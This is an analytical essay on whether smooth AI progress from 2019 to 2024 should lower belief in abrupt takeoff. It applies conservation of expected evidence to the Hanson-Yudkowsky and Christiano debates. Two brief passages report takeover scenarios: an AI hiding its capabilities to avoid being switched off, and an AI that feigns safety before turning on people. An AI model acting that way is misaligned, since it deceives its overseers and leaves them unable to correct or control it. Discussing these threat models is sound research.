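# Would early jumps in AI have counted as evidence for abrupt takeoff? A symmetry test for updates on gradual progress

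## The dispute over takeoff and the question the test asks

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect an abrupt takeoff (also called "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" or "foom") think this will take days to months, and that earlier systems will have changed the world too little to give much warning. People who expect a gradual or "slow" takeoff think slightly weaker systems will transform the world first, so the last steps will extend a trend everyone can already see. The word "slow" is misleading, because a gradual takeoff may still take only a few years.

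Some gradualists argue that AI progressed fairly steadily from 2019 to 2024, so believers in abrupt takeoff should now be less confident. A common reply is that abrupt takeoff concerns a later threshold, when AI can improve itself or becomes fully general, so progress before then is not evidence either way. Applying the symmetry test to this reply means asking whether the people who give it would have counted sudden jumps between 2019 and 2024 as support for their view.

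### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the classic exchange on takeoff in late 2008, on a blog they shared. They debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the subject in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects all three.

Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to become far smarter than anything else in existence within weeks or hours. His main reason was recursive self-improvement. Human researchers' brains stay the same as they improve AI, but once an AI does the research, each improvement also improves the researcher. In a 2008 passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reprints, Yudkowsky argued that this loop should either die out or accelerate, because steady progress would require an unlikely exact balance. For example,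 if each improvement lets the AI find another 0.9 times as large, the total gain never exceeds ten times the first. If the factor is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last until the AI reaches physical limits. Only a factor that stays very close to 1 gives steady progress. Yudkowsky also cited evolution. Human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can do, which "lightly" suggested to him that there is a critical threshold in general intelligence.

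Hanson expected AI to arrive more as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. If self-improving tools could give a small group a runaway lead, Engelbart's team seemed likely to get one. It gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, as well as a few big ones. In later remarks quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he compared the idea of an AI redesigning itself in a hidden laboratory to a super-villain comic, and said that in 60 years of AI research the high-level design of systems had mattered only modestly for their performance.

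*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) describes Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate as predicting a takeoff that lasts anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. That range is much wider than "weeks or hours", so it is harder to say what would count against the view.

By 2018 the leading defender of gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a powerful general AI would have almost as big an impact. If both premises are true, the worse version will come first and change the world before the better one arrives. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He thought the best argument for abrupt takeoff was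 the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, but he considered it weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be selecting their systems for usefulness.

He also stated the disagreement in a form that events could settle. On his criterion, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, any one-year doubling would meet the criterion, because output would also double over a four-year interval containing that year, barring a collapse. World output now doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. So even a "slow" takeoff requires growth at nearly seven times today's rate. Alexander reports that Christiano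 still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so evidence could move him substantially in either direction.

### What "speed" refers to

The word "speed" covers several questions in this literature, and the years from 2019 to 2024 bear on them very unequally.

Progress before the threshold means progress that anyone could observe, such as test scores, the games a system won, and the length of the tasks it could finish. A jump here means progress on a stated measure far above what its earlier trend predicted. Whether jumps occurred is an empirical question, though sometimes a messy one.

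In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, which places it after the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). (Language models drafted most of this RAND Corporation review, and human researchers checked and revised it.) Nobody could observe this stage between 2019 and 2024, and it is also the stage on which the two camps differ least. In an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano described rough agreement among safety researchers that by the time human-level AI exists, progress has probably already exploded. He said the main disagreement was about what happens before that. Sarma and colleagues also describe a dissenting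 position, that limits in hardware, data or theory could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI that is genuinely superintelligent.

Christiano's criterion instead measures the economic impact of early systems, which may not rise with their ability. Alexander gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting output to stay flat while ability rises. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road long after the cars work, and an AI that expects humans to switch it off may hide how capable it is. Sarma and colleagues add that rapid gains could happen inside a laboratory before it deploys anything.

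Arithmetic alone can produce the same gap. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that a small AI sector can accelerate for a long time with little effect on the total. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows at 3 percent. Total output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion. If the AI part instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about two years, and total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before that doubling begins. This takeoff is fast by the same criterion, even though the AI sector stayed on its trend throughout.

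A steady climb in test scores is therefore not the same as a gradual takeoff. Using it to forecast takeoff requires a premise that connects progress before the threshold with what happens at the threshold. People who believe in abrupt takeoff may or may not hold such a premise. It is often hard to tell from what they say about their theory, and what they would have said about an early jump is a better guide.

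### The missing leap

Suppose Anna thought in 2021 that an abrupt takeoff was likely. If a laboratory had suddenly produced a system years ahead of the trend in 2022, she would have told her friends that this was just the sort of thing she had been warning about. No such leap came, and her friends ask whether she is now a little less sure. She says no, because her view is about what happens at the threshold, and the lack of a leap in 2022 isn't evidence either way.

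A few terms from Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how evidence should change degrees of belief, help explain what is wrong here. For example, a woman finds a damp patch on her ceiling. Either the roof or a pipe is leaking, and from what she knows of the house, she gives the roof a probability of 25 percent, which is her prior. Heavy rain is on the way. She estimates that the patch has a 60 percent chance of growing overnight if the roof is leaking and a 10 percent chance if a pipe is.

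In the morning the patch has grown. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, here 60/10, or 6. To update, she multiplies her odds by it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her prior odds on the roof were 1 to 3. They become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, so her new probability for the roof, the posterior, is 67 percent.

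If the patch had not grown, the likelihood ratio would have been 40/90, or about 0.44, and her posterior about 13 percent. Growth raises her probability of a leaking roof more than no growth lowers it. Measured in bits of evidence, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of two to one, growth is worth about 2.6 bits for a leaking roof and no growth about 1.2 bits against. She cannot count growth as evidence for a leaking roof and its absence as no evidence at all. The theorem of conservation of expected evidence generalizes this point.

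Anna is trying to do that. If a leap in 2022 was more probable given a coming abrupt takeoff than given a gradual one, its absence should make her somewhat less confident in abrupt takeoff. If it was equally probable on both views, she would have been wrong to cite a leap as evidence. To apply the symmetry test, she asks whether she would have counted a leap as support for abrupt takeoff, and whether she would have been right to. If both answers are yes, the absence of a leap has to count against abrupt takeoff.

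Anna can consistently say that her hypothesis and its rival gave the same probability to what happened in 2022, so it isn't evidence for either. But then a leap that year wouldn't have been evidence for her hypothesis either. Failing the test also doesn't tell her how far to change her view. That depends on how probable a leap was under each hypothesis, and if leaps were improbable under both, a year without one should hardly change her view.

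### Warning time

What Anna should believe matters in practice mainly because it affects how much warning she should expect. This came up briefly in the original debate, when Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

According to Alexander, a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening before the situation turned desperate. Researchers could test AIs slightly below human level and learn from what went wrong, and governments would have time to get involved. But no single actor would control the outcome, which would depend on the usual competition among states and companies. In an abrupt takeoff, the methods for making an AI safe would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and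 error on comparable systems, and whoever built the first such AI might decide everything. The slower the takeoff people expect, the more sense it makes for them to work on steering governments and companies rather than on getting every technical detail right in advance. Christiano pictured safety strategies playing out in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while others pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage.

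Preparing for one kind of takeoff uses people and money that could go to preparing for the other. Hanson thought someone should be doing Yudkowsky's work on the abrupt scenario even if its chances were rather small. His complaint was that if enough people overestimated those chances, the scenario would draw too much attention away from other important ones. The probability is therefore worth arguing over. A funder who lowers her probability of abrupt takeoff from 70 to 50 percent after years of smooth progress has a reason to move some of her money from theory into tests of present systems and advice to governments. If those years were not evidence against abrupt takeoff, she has moved the money for no good reason, and an abrupt takeoff would leave her little time to move it back.

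## The rule: what confirms when present must disconfirm when absent

Whether the funder should have moved her money depends partly on a short theorem about probability, which rules out Anna's one-sided treatment of the missing leap. Yudkowsky (2007) named the theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and derived it in three lines, though statisticians already knew the general result as the law of total expectation.

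### The derivation

Let H be the hypothesis that takeoff will be abrupt, and let E be the observation of a jump in some particular year. P(H) is the probability Anna gives H now, and P(H|E) is the probability she should give it if she sees a jump. Either she will see one or she won't, so P(H) splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(H|E) × P(E), and the other part splits up in the same way. So:

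P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is an average of the two beliefs Anna might hold a year from now, each weighted by her chance of ending up with it. This average has to equal her belief today.

Moving the terms around shows what this means for the two updates:

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not E)] × P(not E)

The left side is the rise in her belief after a jump, times the chance of a jump. The right side is the fall in her belief after a year without one, times the chance of such a year. As long as both outcomes are possible, the two sides can be equal only if her belief would fall after a year without a jump whenever it would rise after a jump. If a jump would not change her belief, neither would a year without one. H is then a silent hypothesis, meaning that it gives the observation the same probability as its rival does.

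Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky points out that someone who followed a single case would have heard only one of these arguments, and that Spee noticed the pattern because he had seen many. For the same reason, Yudkowsky says, scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. The years from 2019 to 2024 happened only once, so the only way to learn what Anna would have said about a leap is to ask her or find out how she reacted to one at some other time.

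### One year with and without a jump

Suppose Anna starts at 50 percent. She thinks that in any given year a jump has a 40 percent chance of happening if takeoff will be abrupt and a 10 percent chance if it will be gradual. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

Imagine 100 equally likely histories. Fifty of them lead to an abrupt takeoff, and 20 of those contain a jump this year. The other 50 lead to a gradual takeoff, and 5 of those contain a jump. So if Anna sees a jump, she is in one of 25 histories, of which 20 lead to an abrupt takeoff, and her belief should rise to 80 percent. If she sees none, she is in one of the other 75, of which 30 lead to an abrupt takeoff, and her belief should fall to 40 percent. The average comes out as the theorem requires:

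0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

A jump raises Anna's credence in abrupt takeoff by 30 points, and a quiet year lowers it by 10. The fall is a third the size of the rise because a quiet year is three times as likely as a jump. The jump provides 2 bits of evidence for abrupt takeoff, and the quiet year provides about 0.6 bits against it, which Anna rounds down to zero.

How far a quiet year should move her depends on how likely she thought a jump was. If she had put the chances at 8 and 2 percent, a jump would still have taken her to 80 percent, because the ratio is still four to one, but a quiet year would have taken her only from 50 to about 48. With chances of 90 and 22.5 percent, the ratio is again four to one, but a quiet year would have taken her down to 11. So we need to know how much someone expected a jump, as well as how much it would have impressed them.

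A fossil whose form lies between those of two living species is evidence that the two share an ancestor, so failing to find one must be evidence against a shared ancestor. That evidence is weak because very few animals leave fossils. If the chance of finding such a fossil is 2 percent given a shared ancestor and 0.1 percent otherwise, an unsuccessful search lowers the odds of a shared ancestor by only about 2 percent.

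In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer thinks this kind of account misses something about how scientists who study the deep past work. They treat missing evidence as important even where they had little hope of finding any. He argues that they are justified because appealing to missing evidence gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses connected with the main one. This is a good reason to investigate why evidence is missing, but it does not change how much its absence should change anyone's beliefs in the meantime.

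For AI, the obvious auxiliary hypothesis is that outsiders would have seen any jump. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, stresses that the theorem balances observing something against not observing it. Not seeing a jump is different from seeing that there was none. Suppose laboratories keep half of all jumps secret. Anna's chance of seeing one is then 20 percent if takeoff will be abrupt and 5 percent if it will be gradual. A visible jump would still raise her probability of abrupt takeoff to 80 percent, but a year without one would lower it only to about 46 percent. Secrecy therefore weakens the evidence from years without a visible jump but doesn't eliminate it.

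### Predicting the direction of an update

Suppose Anna has a 75 percent chance of being less confident next year and a 25 percent chance of being much more confident. She shouldn't lower her confidence today, because the large possible increase balances the smaller, likelier decrease. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which shares its title with Yudkowsky's post, is therefore wrong, if taken literally, to advise anyone who can foresee changing her belief in a particular direction to change it now.

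Demski lists this among the common mistakes. His example is a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample makes her slightly more confident, as she knew it would, and these small gains balance the small chance that a counterexample will destroy her belief. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same correction in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election is also 99 percent sure that the newspaper she is about to open will make her more confident.

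So someone who believed in abrupt takeoff in 2019 could have known that her confidence would probably fall by 2024, and her belief in 2019 would still have been reasonable. Critics can't fault her for failing to foresee the decline, only for keeping the same confidence if those years passed without jumps.

Carlsmith also gives a limit for checking people's stated views. Nobody should think there is more than a one in x chance that their probability for something will later be x times as high. Suppose Ben gives abrupt takeoff a 20 percent chance and says that a big jump next year would raise that to 80 percent. The jump would multiply his probability by four, so he can't consistently give it more than a 25 percent chance. If he gives it exactly 25 percent, a year without a jump must lower his probability of abrupt takeoff to zero.

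Carlsmith applies this to people who worry that AI will cause a catastrophe. He thinks some of them accept early evidence that they are right but stay just as confident when it doesn't appear. He recalls overhearing one of them say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Carlsmith allows that some dangers give little warning, so things may look fine until shortly before they go wrong. Someone who thinks AI is like this can stay worried through a long calm, but she can't also treat an early alarm as confirmation of the same claim.

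### Five quiet years

Anna should update once for each of the five years from 2019 to 2024 if the years are independent, meaning that for a given type of takeoff, a jump in one year doesn't change the chance of a jump in another. Each quiet year then multiplies her odds by 60/90, or two thirds. Five quiet years multiply them by about 0.13, which lowers her belief from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

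But the years may have a common cause. Suppose a single fact about how AI works determines whether the whole period is jumpy, with a jump every year, or smooth, with none. The chance of a jumpy period is 40 percent if takeoff will be abrupt and 10 percent if it will be gradual. After the first quiet year, Anna knows that the period is smooth, and her belief in abrupt takeoff falls to 40 percent. The next four years don't change her belief, because she already knew they would be quiet.

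Real cases probably lie in between. Say the period has an 80 percent chance of being jumpy if takeoff will be abrupt and a 20 percent chance if it will be gradual, and each year of a jumpy period has an even chance of containing a jump. The chance of a jump in any single year is still 40 percent if takeoff will be abrupt and 10 percent if it will be gradual. But a quiet year might now happen by chance in a jumpy period, so each further quiet year gives Anna a little more information. Her probability of abrupt takeoff can't fall below 20 percent, however, because it would be 20 percent even if she knew the period was smooth.

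| Quiet years so far | Years independent | Partly shared cause | One fact decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% | 40% |
| 3 | 23% | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% | 40% |

The years from 2019 to 2024 were surely not independent. For most of that time, a handful of laboratories were building larger and larger versions of the same kind of neural network, and if that method tends to produce smooth progress, it would have done so every year. So someone who began with Anna's numbers should not go as low as 12 percent. The result also depends on the starting point. A person who began at 90 percent would end at about 54 percent if the years were independent and about 86 percent if one fact decided them all.

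Whether the years are independent also matters for jumps. If they are, a second jump is as strong evidence as the first, and two jumps in two years take Anna from 50 percent to 94. If one underlying fact determines what happens in every year, the first jump takes her to 80 percent and the second adds nothing. She has to make the same assumption about shared causes for jumps and quiet years, so if she counts each jump as separate evidence, she can't count five quiet years as a single observation.

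A record that includes a jump can still count against abrupt takeoff. Suppose the years are independent, and one of the five contains a jump while the other four are quiet. The jump multiplies Anna's odds by 4 and the quiet years multiply them by about 0.2, for a combined factor of 0.79. Her probability falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If she counted only the jump, she would put it at 80 percent.

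### What a failed test establishes

Now suppose Anna says that a jump in 2022 would have raised her belief from 50 percent to 80, and that it stayed at 50 because no jump came. She had given a jump a 25 percent chance. The average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is then 57.5 percent, which doesn't match the 50 percent she started with.

A bookmaker could make money from this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. At the start of 2022, Anna gives abrupt takeoff a 50 percent chance, so she sells the bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if takeoff turns out to be abrupt. She also pays him $7.50 for a ticket that pays $30 if there is a jump that year, which is fair at 25 percent. If a jump comes, she raises her estimate to 80 percent and buys back the takeoff ticket for $80. She loses $30 on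 that ticket and collects $30 on the jump ticket, so she is down the $7.50 she paid for the jump ticket. If no jump comes, her estimate stays at 50 percent and she buys back the takeoff ticket for $50. The jump ticket pays nothing, so she is again down $7.50. On a $100 ticket, that is the gap between 57.5 percent, the average of her possible later estimates weighted by their chances, and the 50 percent she started with.

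She can fix this by accepting that the quiet year was evidence against abrupt takeoff and going down to 40 percent. Or she can concede that citing a jump as evidence would have been a mistake and stay at 50 percent, as she would have after a jump. The bookmaker can't profit from either fix, and the theorem gives her no reason to prefer one.

A third option is to change the number she started from. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) discusses a person who realizes that almost anything she could learn about a subject would push her the same way. The post concludes that her prior was too low and she should raise it. Anna could likewise say that she should have been at 57.5 percent at the start of 2022, and that the quiet year brought her down to 50. This is consistent, but she would be accepting that the quiet year counted against her view. She would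 also need a reason for the higher starting point other than that it lets her end up where she wanted to be.

### What Anna would have said and what her hypothesis implies

So far we have treated Anna's prediction of how she would have reacted as if it were how she ought to have reacted. These can differ, and philosophers have worked out what happens when they do. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which a person's present degree of belief should equal the degree of belief she expects to have later. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) gives a simple argument for a principle of this kind. Suppose someone's degree of belief is 0.5, and she knows that an experiment will change it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. She would be better off at 0.3 now, since it is closer than 0.5 to every value she might end up with.

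But people sometimes expect to believe things for bad reasons. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, repeats an example in which a person knows she is about to take a drug that will make her 99 percent sure she can fly by flapping her arms. She shouldn't be that sure now. Briggs concludes that Reflection applies only to people who are certain they will update correctly on true evidence. Briggs offers a corrected version for everyone else, in which they subtract from their future belief the amount by which they expect it to be too high.

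Perhaps Anna would have gone to 80 percent after a jump mostly because her friends were all excited and the news was full of it. If she thinks 20 points of that rise would have been an overreaction, the jump would have justified only 60 percent, and the quiet year should take her down to about 47 instead of 40. If she thinks the whole rise would have been an overreaction, she should stay at 50, but she has then conceded that citing the jump would have been a mistake. Her position can fall anywhere between accepting the full downward update and fully withdrawing the citation, and she has to say where.

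What Anna would have said shows only what she thought her theory implied. The likelihood ratio depends on whether early jumps really are more probable in worlds heading for an abrupt takeoff, and answering that takes an argument about AI. For instance, if rare insights drive progress both before and after the threshold, early jumps and an abrupt takeoff should tend to occur together. But if only self-improvement at the threshold makes takeoff abrupt, the two may be unrelated.

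Someone can therefore pass the symmetry test and still be wrong. Suppose Clara also believes in abrupt takeoff, but she has always said that nothing before the threshold matters, and when a jump did occur she told people not to read anything into it. She is consistent, but if rare insights drive progress throughout, she was wrong to dismiss the jump and is wrong to dismiss the quiet years. In that case, she and Anna, who have the same prior and the same evidence, should both become less confident in abrupt takeoff.

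The test also works only on individuals. Suppose Anna and Clara both believe in abrupt takeoff. Anna cites every jump as evidence for it and is otherwise silent, while Clara speaks up only in quiet years, to explain that they prove nothing. A listener who treats them as one camp will hear it count every jump and dismiss every quiet year, and may accuse it of cheating. But Clara hasn't cheated, and Anna has only if she also refuses to update in quiet years. Applying the test fairly requires knowing what the same person said, or would have said, in both situations.

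## What writings before 2020 implied about the progress that would come first

Before 2020, people on both sides wrote a good deal about how AI would reach the threshold and what would happen then. They didn't yet know how 2019 to 2024 would turn out, so their writings are good evidence of how they would have interpreted an early jump. Few of them forecast the years before the threshold, so readers mostly have to infer their expectations from their other claims. Some claims are only about what happens after the threshold, so earlier events can't test them. Others imply that few useful systems will come before it. In a handful of passages, people said outright that early progress was evidence.

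### Claims about what follows the threshold

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two ideas that people often treat as one: "sudden emergence", in which a long series of mostly inconsequential systems ends in a sudden jump to an extremely capable one, and an "explosive aftermath", in which the jump comes after such a system exists. According to *Sudden emergence*, an entry in the AI safety wiki Issawiki, it is often unclear which of these someone means by "hard takeoff". The years from 2019 to 2024 can be evidence about sudden emergence, but someone who believes only in an explosive aftermath may have no reason to expect anything unusual in those years.

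Yudkowsky's argument from recursive self-improvement is about what happens once an AI can do AI research, and such an AI could arrive gradually or suddenly. He mostly continues this argument in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he considers how much an AI gains by working to improve itself. He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" (p. 627 of the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky), meaning that better methods would matter more than extra hardware during an intelligence explosion. Neither steady progress nor a series of jumps before the explosion would contradict that.

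But some of Yudkowsky's evidence about what would happen after AI crossed a threshold came from before any such crossing. He wrote that the larger size of human brains "tells us very little", because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly algorithmic (p. 613). If a sudden gain in the evolution of apes is evidence about AI, the history of AI should be evidence too. Yudkowsky could answer that the gain came somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, and that AI had not yet reached that range. AI progress would then be uninformative until AI reached the range and highly informative afterwards, so anyone who gives this answer needs a way to tell when AI has reached it.

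Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is harder to classify. His definition of takeoff, which *Redefining Fast Takeoff* restates, begins only at human-level AI, but he also discussed how AI might reach that level. He suggested that if one missing insight held AI back for a long time, finding it might take a system from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. He also described a scenario in which AI gradually spreads through cars, factories and armies over many years, and people come to trust it, before an AI that has only pretended to be safe turns on them. Someone who had read the first passage would be more surprised by the useful AI systems of the early 2020s than someone who had read the second.

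### Few useful precursors

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, was more explicit. Issawiki's *Will there be significant changes to the world prior to some critical…* (2020) attributes to him a much-discussed remark from an online exchange in October 2017. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about the world as broadly as people can, was likely to be "a discrete research target". He expected all the abilities to come at once, rather than researchers building a human-level surgeon, then a chemist, then a programmer. On the way, he wrote, "you might not get many useful precursor or spin-off technologies."

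His reason was that humans didn't evolve separate mental modules for physics, chemistry and computer science. These abilities came as by-products of others that evolution had selected for. Another participant replied that the brain might still be like a toolbox. No single tool can build a wardrobe, but each does a narrow job, and together they can handle most projects. If general intelligence works like this, researchers can make the tools one at a time, and many will be useful long before the set is complete.

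Bensinger said only that there "might not" be many useful precursors to AGI, so the chatbots and coding assistants of the early 2020s don't refute him. They still count against his view because they were useful and came before AGI, and they would count against it even if they had arrived in jumps.

Yudkowsky's claims about insights and hardware have a similar implication. In 2008 he wrote that "architecture", meaning the design of a mind as opposed to its knowledge, "is mostly about deep insights" (p. 406). In the 2011 debate he said "about ten" insights were still needed (p. 445), though he also said there might be only one or two important ones (p. 450). In a comment in late 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (p. 257). He thought a superintelligence could design such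 a mind for a much smaller machine.

If Yudkowsky was right that a desktop computer was enough, offices had owned the necessary hardware for years and only the design was missing. Whoever found the last piece of the design could go from a weak program to a human-level mind without buying more hardware, and weaker versions might have little time to spread. If hardware is the limit instead, ability should rise as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, and outsiders can watch this happen. Yudkowsky left some room for the second case in 2013, when he said he could not call it implausible that a large organization would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start (p. 628).

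If AI is missing ten insights, whether to expect early jumps depends on whether each insight is useful without the others. If each one is, AI should advance in visible jumps. Suppose the ten come at random over fifty years, so that a given five-year period has about a 35 percent chance of containing none. Five years without a jump would then lower a 50 percent belief in the ten-insight view to about 26 percent, if the rival view rules out jumps in that period. But if the insights are useful only together, there may be no jumps or useful systems until near the end. We would not expect a steady stream of improving products in either case.

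Hanson denied the premise, saying in 2011 that "powerful architectural insights are quite rare" (p. 496). He had suggested in an earlier comment that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few that apply widely and many that apply narrowly (p. 144). On this view, an occasional jump is unsurprising, but most progress comes from small improvements.

Others argued that the precursors themselves would be powerful. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made his case about slightly worse versions at greater length and applied it to military power as well as economic growth. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services. These would gradually automate tasks, including AI research, so AI could speed up its own development without any single self-improving agent. Drexler's account includes the feedback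 loop Yudkowsky relied on, but it begins with useful systems already in wide use.

Replying to Christiano's arguments in 2018, one participant who explained MIRI's position said the dispute was less about months versus years than about whether "proto-AGI" would come first and be nearly as good in every strategically important way. Even attentive readers had trouble finding the argument against this. The 2020 Issawiki entry listed it among the most confusing questions, in particular why Yudkowsky and MIRI expected no significant changes before the threshold. The entry treated Christiano's view as a reasonable default.

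AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed eleven arguments for a jump near AGI in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The review had the same problem. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) explained that she had started the collection because the debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence seemed to be in private conversations.

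One of the eleven, which the reviewers called "Starting high", was that the first AGI might already do very well on some important measure, with no earlier progress to extrapolate from. One reason they listed for this was that AGI might not come in working but low-quality versions. They said they did not understand the basis for that reason well enough to relay it, but suggested it might mean that half a word processor is of no use to anyone, even if its programmers are making steady progress. They objected to the argument as a whole because people usually have other ways to get what a new technology provides. If an AI suddenly gained an ability that transformed the economy, older and broader measures, such as how well firms turn resources into profit, would have to jump too, and important measures of that kind rarely do.

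### Early progress as evidence

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found a jump of a little over five years in chess programs in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare in all of technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five of these. None of the arguments it reviewed convinced it that AGI was much more likely than other technologies to bring such a jump.

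The reviewers labeled one argument "Awesome AlphaZero". Some people thought AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by playing against itself, was a recent jump in the ability to play many games with one system. The reviewers hadn't checked this, but they said they would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. They would also give more credit to the popular expectation of a jump, even without a good explicit argument for it, so their estimate might rise by more than the new base rate alone would justify.

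This is a clear statement by doubters that an early jump would have been evidence. By the theorem, a search that found no such jump should make them a little more doubtful, but the change would be small. Suppose they gave a jump near AGI a 10 percent chance, thought they had a 5 percent chance of finding a substantial recent jump, and would have raised the first estimate to 20 percent if they found one. Finding none would lower that estimate to about 9.5 percent. People who think early jumps are likely should make a much larger adjustment when none occur.

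*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) applies the same reasoning to the date of AGI. It argues that if AGI were close, one would expect "ground-breaking progress all the time". Some people had counted AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 as such progress, but the piece found nothing comparable in the two and a half years that followed and took this as evidence against AGI within ten years. How soon AGI comes is a separate question from how abruptly it comes. Quick, smooth progress would favor an early date but count against an abrupt takeoff.

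Yudkowsky also treated early systems as relevant. In a remark that Issawiki quotes, he named two things that bear on the dispute: how fast AI's abilities grow relative to people's, and how many different tasks benefit from a single investment, such as a new chip or neural network design. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted a Go program as evidence for his side against Hanson. His essay of the same year, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is about the lack of an agreed signal for when to act, not a lack of progress.

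Other participants also thought the history of AI could change their views. Issawiki's *Secret sauce for intelligence* collects the evidence people had offered on whether AGI requires one big breakthrough. One suggestion was to list the conceptual advances already made in AI, such as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and extrapolate how many more were needed. According to the entry, people who expect such a breakthrough think progress is lumpy. If they mean progress in general, and not just the last step, they should expect early progress to be lumpy too.

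In the 2017 exchange, a participant who leaned towards Hanson said two things would push him "somewhat strongly" towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data in which AI systems gradually became more capable without becoming more complex. Such smooth progress would support Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence is simple, but the absence of jumps would count against an abrupt takeoff. The same five years could therefore reasonably move a person towards him on the first question and away from him on the second.

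### An audit of the debate

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger scored the collected debate. To avoid picking out especially good or bad predictions, the blogger used only this volume and looked mostly at claims its authors had made more than once. The blogger asked whether the next fifteen years would have surprised someone who believed Hanson in 2008 more than someone who believed Yudkowsky. The blogger thought five of the disagreements were fairly clear and the rest were open to interpretation.

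| Yudkowsky's side of the disagreement | Verdict in 2023 | Bearing on abrupt takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge will not produce AI | Yudkowsky right | Little |
| AI will come before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky ahead, but only weak evidence | Little |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson right | Whether one project can pull ahead |
| Improvements to one AI will not carry over to others | Hanson right | Whether one project can pull ahead |
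| Algorithms matter more than computing power | Hanson right | Direct |
| A good design can do without accumulated human knowledge | Unclear | Direct |
| Simple designs will work across many domains | Unclear | Indirect |
| A few insights separate AI from human level | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | Direct |

Yudkowsky's clearest win over Hanson was about Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson praised in 2008 (p. 226). Yudkowsky proposed replacing all its English names with random symbols to see what it could still do, and expected that very little would survive beyond some simple mathematics (p. 228). Language models have proved him right about Cyc, but the failure of one slow method doesn't make an abrupt takeoff more likely.

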